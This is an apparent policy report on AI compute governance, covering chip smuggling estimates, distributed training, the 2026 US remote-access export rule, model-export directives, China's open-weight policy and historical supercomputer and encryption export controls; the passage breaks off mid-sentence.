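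Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is far smaller, with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. These figures imply that it needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same compute. Large clusters of Chinese chips should therefore be easier to spot than clusters of the newest American chips with the same compute.

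Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, a total that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes from Epoch, the other 29% still came to almost 6 million. Some of that belongs to Chinese companies and to well-known AI developers and cloud providers, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to unnamed "Other" customers.

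According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and about 18% is in other countries. But companies can also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk puts China's supply, including chips rented abroad, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of this supply is domestic companies' chips and rented access.

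### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would have made up 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, but the range was 1% to 40%.

Later estimates are higher, partly because they cover more time. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide more computing power than chips from all legal and domestic sources combined. Epoch's median for 2025 alone, 480,000, is three times its figure for 2024.

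A ChinaTalk analyst estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, which is well within Epoch's range. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and part of Epoch's model also draws on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers or how much each one sold, both estimates may repeat the mistake.

Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such a mismatch may have innocent causes, but it can appear before anyone catches a smuggler, whereas court cases come much later. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers,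 and the charges became public long after officials had put shipments to the buyer on hold.

### Why a small share can still matter

Smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Barnett points out that a restriction on training can fail if there are enough untracked chips for one large training run, even if they are a small share of the total.

Suppose one owner held a tenth of Epoch's median, or 66,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 0.3% of the world's compute. If those chips ran for 90 days at a fifth of their peak speed, they would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's threshold for the most advanced models and twenty times the European one.

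The amount of untracked compute can grow even as its share of the total falls. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at that rate and the untracked share halved every year, the amount of untracked compute would still rise by 25% a year. A useful indicator would therefore include the number of untracked chips as well as their share, and compare that number with how many are needed for a dangerous model.

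The example's weakness is that it puts all the chips under one owner. Reporters investigating the Chinese grey market found many sellers trading dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, and chips spread across a hundred server rooms are much less useful for training. A single cluster of 66,000 H100-equivalents would also be hard to hide, because it would draw more than 50 megawatts even at the efficiency of Colossus 2. Dispersed chips are a greater threat if their owners can make them work together.

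### Training one model at many sites

In distributed training, computers at separate sites train a single model. The main obstacle is communication, because each site adjusts its copy of the weights using different examples, and the sites must regularly combine their adjustments so that the copies do not diverge.

If a model has 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, a full exchange involves 200 gigabytes. A chip inside one of Nvidia's current racks can send 900 gigabytes a second, so the exchange would take less than a quarter of a second. Over a connection between sites that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, it would take 160 seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange data after every step, they spend 94% of their time waiting. Exchanging data only every 500 steps reduces the waiting to about 3%, but the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges,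 which can make the training less effective.

Public projects have shown that training on scattered computers works on a modest scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers on three continents. It used about a trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. In 2025 the company used a scattered network to refine an existing model with 32 billion weights. Refining a model is easier to spread out, because much of the work is generating answers, which each computer can do by itself. These runs set a minimum for what is possible, but they are weak evidence of how large a well-funded secret project could be in late 2026.

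Training a model across a group of sites that are each too small to need monitoring is a bigger problem for regulators than training it across a company's own large data centres, because regulators know where the large centres are. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder for each site to hold a large model. Governments could also lower the size at which monitoring begins, but this would bring in many more owners. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, although a competent group could disguise its traffic, or they could leave the search to intelligence agencies.

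The most useful measure for a government would be the compute used in the largest training run spread across small sites, as a fraction of the compute that a dangerous model needs. A rapid rise would give warning before rules based on large sites stopped working. However, the measure would miss secret runs, which matter most.

### From selling chips to renting them

Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips owned by others in data centres outside China. Exporters, however, needed a licence to send such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a subsidiary elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, confirmed this requirement in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

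The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

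"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so 12 million units is roughly 760 H100s. Running at a fifth of their peak speed, that many chips would take about a year to reach the European training threshold. The rule therefore allows ordinary business use but covers almost any serious attempt to train a leading model.

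The rule also adds up the compute at "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole, so a cloud company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's training run among its own connected buildings. A customer who rents small amounts from ten unrelated providers would be harder to catch, because each provider sees only its own part of the run.

The rule still controls goods, since the licence is for the chip, but whether a supplier needs a licence now depends on a service that someone may provide years after the sale. A customs officer can check a shipment once, whereas a cloud company has to keep checking who its customers are, who owns them and how much they use. The rule also covers later changes of use, even by people who had no part in the original export. Enforcement therefore depends more on company records and less on border checks.

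This makes the control more intrusive, but rented access helps the government because a provider can cut off a customer within minutes, which is impossible with a chip smuggled into China. If a licence system kept Chinese customers renting foreign chips under supervision, it would preserve the option of cutting them off, which a complete ban would give up. The effect of the November rule will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

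The same rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American companies. But it also removes most of an unenforced rule from January 2025, including a category for controlling exports of model weights, the files that training produces.

### Do the controls speed up substitution?

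Critics argue that chip controls shorten the period in which they are effective. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has a reason to buy from Huawei, whose revenue then pays for better chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero and that Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips for the year. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

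Customers can also help a supplier improve. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies use it for demanding work and report what breaks. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, especially since many publish their models and may be willing to share technical details. This is still at an early stage. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

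The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, argues that Huawei is not catching up. It found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projected that they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Epoch's forecast for 2027 is almost the same, but it doesn't independently confirm CFR's, because both rely on the companies' published plans. These figures measure how fast the chips do arithmetic. Memory speed often matters more when a chip runs a finished model, and Epoch calculates that Huawei's best chip, if it costs about $20,000, may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. Chinese chips could therefore become good substitutes for American ones in running models years before they do in training them.

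Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market is weak evidence that American controls caused China to switch to domestic chips. The United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of it. In January 2026 the US government also opened a route for some chip sales to China, with a Federal Register notice capping shipments of each product at half the amount sold for use in the United States. China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom and would probably have continued without any controls.

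Much of the disagreement comes from treating controls on finished chips and controls on the means of making them as the same thing. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales give Huawei customers, while restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many it can serve. The evidence for 2026 fits both effects, since demand for Huawei's chips is strong but its output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's. A government that blocked the chips but allowed sales of the machines would give Huawei more customers and help it make enough chips to serve them.

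Epoch finds that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. If they chose domestic chips even when Nvidia's were available, that would be one sign that substitution was succeeding. The November rule will make this sign harder to interpret, because companies that lose their rented Nvidia chips may turn to Huawei whether or not its chips are good enough.

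## Government powers and economic dependence on AI

Export controls on chips limit which models a developer can train. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic instead controlled finished models, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR) describes as a first for a frontier model. Later that year, officials in Washington and Beijing both sought more say over AI models, while hundreds of organisations lobbied against limits on open-weight models. New powers can keep a governance window open, but they could become too expensive to use as the economy grows more dependent on AI.

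### The licence requirement of June 2026

The directive required a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the directive, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

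*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) treats the reversal at the end of June as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. But the government may have got what it wanted. Stanciuc reports that it dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable 5 returned gradually to the public, but the government kept some influence over the stronger model, Mythos 5, which was at first cleared only for US organisations. Anthropic said it would coordinate wider access with the government.

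The content of the commitments would help settle the question. But when the controls ended, it was unclear what Anthropic had changed, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

By using this power, the US government may also have weakened it. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), former US official Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. Customers who switch are beyond the reach of future American directives. Khan was forecasting two weeks after the shutdown, not reporting a measured effect.

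### Licensing without a statute

Ten days before the directive, an executive order had asked agencies to develop a voluntary evaluation process in which developers might give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The section on this process explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

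In practice the government soon had more influence than that. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

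These events show that the US government can delay or withdraw a closed American model. They are weaker evidence that it will still be able to in a few years, because an informal system depends on companies' cooperation and can change with the administration. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

A court ruling could also limit the government's power to license model weights, even if the technology didn't change. Vagle considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026). Officials who track only chips and benchmarks would miss such a ruling.

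The November 2026 midterms made an AI statute more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) also considers strong legislation much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. The article finds little sign that AI decided votes outside some local contests. The result is better evidence of Kingdon's policy window, the willingness of politicians to act, than of whether a given measure would still work.

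### What remains after publication

Nobody could carry out an order like the June directive for a model whose weights are already public. Khawam argues that export controls can still work in that case, but only at the right chokepoints.

One possible chokepoint is before publication, when a government can still forbid a developer under its jurisdiction to release a model's weights. This is of limited use to the United States while the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that China's support for open weights takes advantage of the fact that the US has no legal tools to regulate weights once they are public.

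American officials have therefore considered restricting Chinese developers and their American users. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Listing an AI developer would in effect stop US companies from using its models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions. Such measures would restrict law-abiding American businesses but do little to stop criminals who already have copies of the models.

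Other chokepoints are further back in the supply chain. According to an article in Just Security, controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to stop industrial-scale distillation and to require safety tests of every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. All of these measures affect future models but not those already published.

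### Whether China will keep publishing

The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights, an option Washington lacks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt about Beijing's power to do so, but judged in August that it had not decided how to balance openness against control. President Xi Jinping had called in July for more open source and sharing, which some observers took as an endorsement of open-weight releases whatever the risk. Webster points out that Xi called for security and controllability in the same speech. Shortly before the speech, according to CNAS (2026), the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, possibly by banning public release.

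Open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and help Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff. They also ease the chip shortage, because a company with too few chips to serve its users can let them run the model themselves. American chip controls may therefore encourage the open releases that worry American officials. If so, a Chinese developer that obtained plenty of chips would have less reason to publish its weights.

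Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is the more plausible of two risks that might change Beijing's mind. He doubts that the fear of dissidents using open models would do so, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware.

On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, citing cyber misuse among its reasons. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports.

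The draft has large exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it excludes technology that is already public and access through a developer's website, app or programming interface, and that it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The American directive of June did nearly the reverse by cutting off foreigners who were using models on Anthropic's own servers. The Chinese approach fits the technology better, because a company can later withdraw hosted access.

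Analysts interpret the draft differently. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open-weight models. A columnist in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so now. The draft also resembles the tiered system that Cheung and Wang forecast in August, in which basic capabilities would be released freely, frontier ones would undergo security review and the most sensitive would be confined to China.

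The exemptions make the columnist's reading more convincing for now, but the final rules matter more than the draft. Public comment closed on 15 November. The draft gave other governments some notice, because exporters had to register certain transfers from the day it appeared. If China published those registrations, foreign governments could watch them for signs that developers were withholding models.

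### Measuring dependence

The best-known figures on reliance concern Chinese models. CNAS (2026) reported in April that their share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, and that developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. The 61% figure excludes less popular models, so it probably exaggerates the rise. Because both sources start from similar shares, CNAS's workload figures may describe OpenRouter's customers more than the whole world.

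Even if the figures are right, they are poor evidence of entrenchment. A share that rises this fast shows that many users can change models easily, so those who switched to Chinese models within a year could probably switch away again. Stronger evidence of lock-in would be a share that stayed high after a better or cheaper rival appeared.

Dependence on open weights also carries less risk of sudden loss than dependence on a hosted service. Anthropic's customers lost two models within hours. If China stopped publishing, a company that had already downloaded a model could keep using it and would lose only the later versions. But an article in Lawfare argues that free weights can draw users into the developer's other tools and services, which are harder to replace.

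A government that is considering withdrawal needs to know what it would cost:

cost of withdrawal = number of users × (cost of switching + monthly loss × months until a replacement works)

Suppose 100,000 firms use a chatbot that each could replace for $500. Withdrawing it would cost them $50 million. A second model is used by only 5,000 firms, but they have built it into their products. Each would spend $200,000 on rebuilding and lose $50,000 a month for four months, so withdrawing it would cost $2 billion. That is 40 times as much, yet a survey that counted users would rank the chatbot as the more expensive one to withdraw.

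Several series bear on entrenchment, but most measure use or spending:

| Quantity | Where data exist | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | The US Census Bureau's regular business survey | A firm may use AI and barely notice its loss |
| Share of model traffic | OpenRouter | Its customers can switch models unusually easily |
| Downloads | Hugging Face and developers | One copy may go unused or serve thousands of people |
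| Sunk investment | Accounts of listed companies | A data centre can run a different model |
| Lobbying | Quarterly disclosures in the US | Totals are not broken down by issue |
| Cost of withdrawal | Customer records from the June shutdown | It was short, and Anthropic's other models still worked |

The June shutdown is the closest thing to a direct test. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had been using the recalled product, and its records should show how many moved to an older model, left for a competitor or stopped work. A regulator could get earlier warning by asking hospitals, banks and public agencies whether they had tried running without their main AI model, and how long the change took. If the typical time rose from two days to three months, withdrawing a model would be getting more disruptive even if the number of users stayed the same.

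### Lobbying as a sign of lock-in or of benefits

In late July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter against early limits on open-weight models. They cited the familiar advantages of control over data and models, and argued that organisations could avoid paying frontier prices for every task. They conceded that developers may have little oversight of weights after release. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) criticises the letter for avoiding mention of China, whose models had prompted the debate.

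On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It said industries across the economy were already seeing benefits such as lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

One can read these appeals as the political side of what Collingridge called entrenchment. The signatories also have more direct interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, so it gains when more people do. Anthropic opposes a blanket ban, and Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but its position also fits its interests, because limits on chips and distillation would slow the competitors that worry the company most.

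However, a government can also learn from lobbying what harm a restriction would do. Hospitals that keep patient data on their own machines and universities that can't afford frontier prices would lose something of value, no matter who lobbies for them. A Brookings article calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to US leadership in AI.

If organisations with no previous investment in open models still choose them over closed ones, they probably see a real advantage. If only existing users stay with open models, the cost of switching is the more likely reason. The distinction matters because governments can reduce switching costs with a long transition period or financial help, whereas restricting open models would forfeit their benefits for as long as the restriction lasted.

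Counting signatories can't settle this. The letter began with roughly thirty companies, according to CEPA, a policy institute, and OpenAI joined days later. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, less than two weeks after the letter began. The campaign grew because officials had just threatened sanctions, not because American businesses had suddenly become more dependent on open weights, so the count mostly reflects how seriously companies took the threat. A better measure would track opposition to the same proposal over several years. Even that could miss years of growing dependence, since companies have little reason to lobby against a measure they think will never pass.

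## Official tests of whether an export control still works

Companies that oppose an export control can argue that it no longer works because buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere. US law has recognised this argument since Congress passed the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, and calls it foreign availability. The test for foreign availability is an official indicator that a governance window has closed.

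### The foreign availability test

An exporter or a committee that advises the Commerce Department on technology can start an assessment by submitting evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets four criteria. The item must be available in fact, come from a source outside the United States, exist in sufficient quantity and be of comparable quality.

Under BIS rules, an item is available in fact to a country that makes it or can get it from a third country. The rules set no minimum quantity, and a quantity is sufficient if it makes the American control ineffective. On quality, the Export Administration Regulations' *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* (2001) define the closely related term "similar quality" by function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life. A foreign computer that was as fast as an American one but kept breaking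 down might therefore fail the quality test.

BIS assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the Secretary of Commerce decides. Under the 1979 Act, a finding of foreign availability meant that the Secretary could no longer require a licence, unless the President determined that lifting the control would harm national security. In that case, the President had to seek negotiations with the supplying countries to end that availability. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 kept the test, and BIS still has to gather the information the Secretary needs.

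Exporters seem to use the test rarely. In an undated notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected only two respondents, each spending 255 hours on a submission. The President can also relax a control without such an assessment, which gives companies an easier route. The government exempted encryption products from the test.

The test is at best a coincident indicator, because the foreign product is already on sale in quantity by the time the evidence meets all four criteria. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the procedure in *Commerce's Assessment of the Foreign Availability of Controlled Items* (1988) and concluded that it could be more effective.

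### When a computer becomes uncontrollable

Export controls on supercomputers led to a more ambitious test. The United States restricted supercomputer exports because the machines help with nuclear weapons design, codebreaking and anti-submarine warfare. From 1991 it defined supercomputers by a score in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials could calculate from the hardware alone. Exporters needed a licence to send computers above a threshold score to certain countries.

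By the mid-1990s, ordinary workstations were approaching the threshold. The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study from Stanford University, and Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, asked whether officials and manufacturers could still keep track of such machines. They judged this from six features:

| Feature | Easier to control | Harder to control |
|---|---|---|
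| Size | Needs special cooling and power | Fits in an ordinary office |
| Price | More than $10 million | Less than about $500,000 for a basic version |
| Number installed | A dozen | Thousands |
| Sales channel | Manufacturer delivers to the user | Dealers resell it |
| Upgrades | Need the manufacturer's engineers | Owner can add processors |
| Age | New | Old enough for a second-hand market |

Upgrades were a particular problem. A Silicon Graphics machine cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. A buyer could import the two-processor version without a special licence and add the other processors later.

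The lower bound for the export-control threshold was the performance of the most powerful computer that nobody could keep track of, or of any faster machine that a country of concern could make or obtain from other sources. The second condition did not affect the bound in 1995, because Western workstations were already faster than the computers that Russia, China and India were building.

Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model of computer becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, once many units are in use and a second-hand market has developed. The products on sale in 1995 therefore indicated the lower bound for 1997, which made product launches a leading indicator. The group put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They conceded that the delay might be only one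 year for some models, because manufacturers often make 70% to 90% of a workstation's sales in its first two years.

The upper bound came from military needs. The authors reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications and asked some of the engineers how much computing power they needed at minimum. One group of important uses, including developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000.

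If *L* is the lower bound and *U* the computing power that an important military use requires, a useful threshold has to satisfy

*L* < threshold ≤ *U*

A threshold below *L* burdens sellers without stopping buyers, and one above *U* allows the sale of computers the control is meant to withhold. Once *L* passes *U*, no threshold can withhold the computers needed for that use. The authors forecast that this would happen to the first group of uses in 1997 and to the second before 2000. Better software would make this happen sooner by reducing the computing power a task needs.

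Each military use therefore had its own governance window. Many had already closed, and governments could not control the computing power needed to design a simple nuclear weapon. But about 250 of the world's 500 most powerful computer installations were above the lower bound, so a government could still restrict the largest machines.

A graph of rising computer speeds could not have shown which windows were still open, because it leaves out how the machines are sold and what anyone needs the extra speed for. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines it delivers itself, but it loses track of thousands sold through dealers.

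### A thousandfold rise

The threshold rose repeatedly over the following years. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, and the later rows of this table apply to the third, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan:

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
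| Fiscal year 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The President also announced changes in July 1999 and February 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise.

Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least once a year, because they thought detailed forecasts were seldom accurate for much longer. More than three years passed between the 1996 and 1999 changes. The civilian threshold rose fourfold from January 1996 to August 2000 and then almost sevenfold in the next 17 months. The jumps probably reflect when officials acted more than how fast computers improved. Goodman and colleagues had complained in 1995 that governments put off reviews until industry pressure built up.

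### Two tests with opposite results

GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) applied the foreign availability test to the same computers and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found only five foreign competitors, three Japanese, one German and one British, all in countries with their own export controls. China's best confirmed machine reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, and one US official believed that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000. GAO concluded that third-tier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Three years earlier, Goodman and colleagues had judged machines twice as powerful to be uncontrollable.

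The Commerce Department dismissed foreign availability as an outdated Cold War concept. GAO replied that the department itself had told Congress in March of that year that controls should be set above the level of foreign availability.

The tests give different results because the legal test counts only sources outside the United States. An American computer that reaches China through a chain of dealers doesn't count, although it defeats the control just as well as a Japanese one. Controllability is therefore the better test, but it is much harder to assess with evidence.

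GAO found the Stanford study weak on this point. The study gave no firm values for its six features, and its estimate of how many installed machines would be too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. It also assumed that preventing leaks had become too expensive without estimating the cost. The government agencies GAO asked about diversions had no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines. However, complete computers did leak, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

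Relaxing the control also made the machines harder to track. Approved export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while recorded exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 to 3,330. Officials who declare a computer uncontrollable and stop licensing it can therefore help make it uncontrollable. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency similarly told GAO that the United States helps create foreign availability by transferring computers and parts.

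The upper bound had a different weakness. The government had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with these computers, but the authors lacked the data and relied on American uses, which can be a poor guide. A Department of Energy study in June 1998 found that India and Pakistan's nuclear tests that May had given them new data, which might make computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS more useful to their nuclear programmes. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not identified what performance levels particular countries would need.

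### Forecasts and clusters

In 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) announced that the 1995 study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. That was much easier to predict than the threshold that mattered, a lower bound of about 7,500 MTOPS. About 85% of the high-performance computers that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997 were rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. The higher forecast may therefore have been premature, but the export figures are inconclusive because owners could upgrade the smaller machines.

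By 1999 the forecast looked far too low if one counts clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share a task. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was more than four times the level Goodman and colleagues had expected the lower bound to pass by the end of the decade, and two and a half times the new threshold of August 2000. A 1998 personal computer was rated at about 408 MTOPS, so about 170 of them would have been enough if their ratings are simply added. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS had become an "outdated and invalid" measure.

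Adding up the performance of a cluster's computers exaggerates what the cluster can do. Goodman and colleagues had left clusters out of their lower bound because the connections between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well at tasks such as image analysis, where each computer can work on its own part, and badly at weather prediction, where the parts constantly exchange data. They were also too bulky and fragile for many uses on ships and aircraft. Goodman and colleagues still thought that about two-thirds of the weapons research and development programmes they examined could run adequately on clusters or networks.

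Years later, officials still disagreed about whether clusters had made high-performance computers impossible to control. The State Department argued that they had, whereas a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not equivalent to a single powerful machine. Each view is right for some uses. Clusters undermined the metric more than they undermined the control, because one number could not distinguish a machine that predicts the weather well from one that predicts it badly.

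In the successor study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) judged the controls still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly difficult to name a use that met three conditions: it was vital to security, a country of concern was able to pursue it, and it would be severely delayed without a computer that governments could still control.

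### Commercial pressure

The Commerce Department paid for the 1995 study, and much of the market data came from computer companies. Even so, Goodman and colleagues went against the industry's wishes on some points. They recommended keeping the controls, saw little reason to set the threshold between 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, and rejected the argument that clusters should raise the lower bound.

There is more reason to suspect the officials who used the study. They could not explain to GAO why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to the study, anything below 4,000 was uncontrollable. A government report on promoting exports had proposed a threshold of 2,000 in 1993, two years before the study. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the officials chose the limit before they had the analysis.

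The evidence of commercial influence is strongest for the 2002 rise to 190,000 MTOPS. A 1997 law required the President to justify each change by addressing foreign supply, all potential military uses and the effect on national security. GAO had already found the justification for the July 1999 change incomplete, in *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). The 2002 change began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies. In his report to Congress, the President then predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, performing at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and he named ten manufacturers.

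GAO contacted all ten companies on the list and found that only Unisys, an American company, was making such a server in May 2002. Several of the others were waiting for software and customers, or had no plans to build one. Commerce officials said they had not done a foreign availability study because industry "had made its case informally". Such a study would have had to cover suppliers outside the United States, and none of the foreign companies on the list was making the server.

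## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

While US officials were raising the limits on supercomputer exports, they were also trying to control exports of encryption software, which is much easier to copy. This software scrambles data so that only someone with the right secret number, the key, can read it. Until 1996 the government listed most encryption products as munitions, and a company needed the State Department's approval to sell them abroad.

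The controls had two purposes, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). They delayed the spread of strong encryption, which helped US intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages, and they let the government see and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials expected to lose some of their ability to read foreign messages eventually, and the controls could at most delay that loss.

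From 1992, mass-market software could be exported easily if it used 40-bit keys. The council's committee looked for an analytical basis for that number, found none, and suspected a political compromise. Banks could use stronger encryption for money transactions, and products that only checked a user's identity were also exempt.

### What a key length means

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and each added bit doubles the search. If the encryption method has no flaw, an attacker has to try the keys one by one and will find the right one, on average, halfway through:

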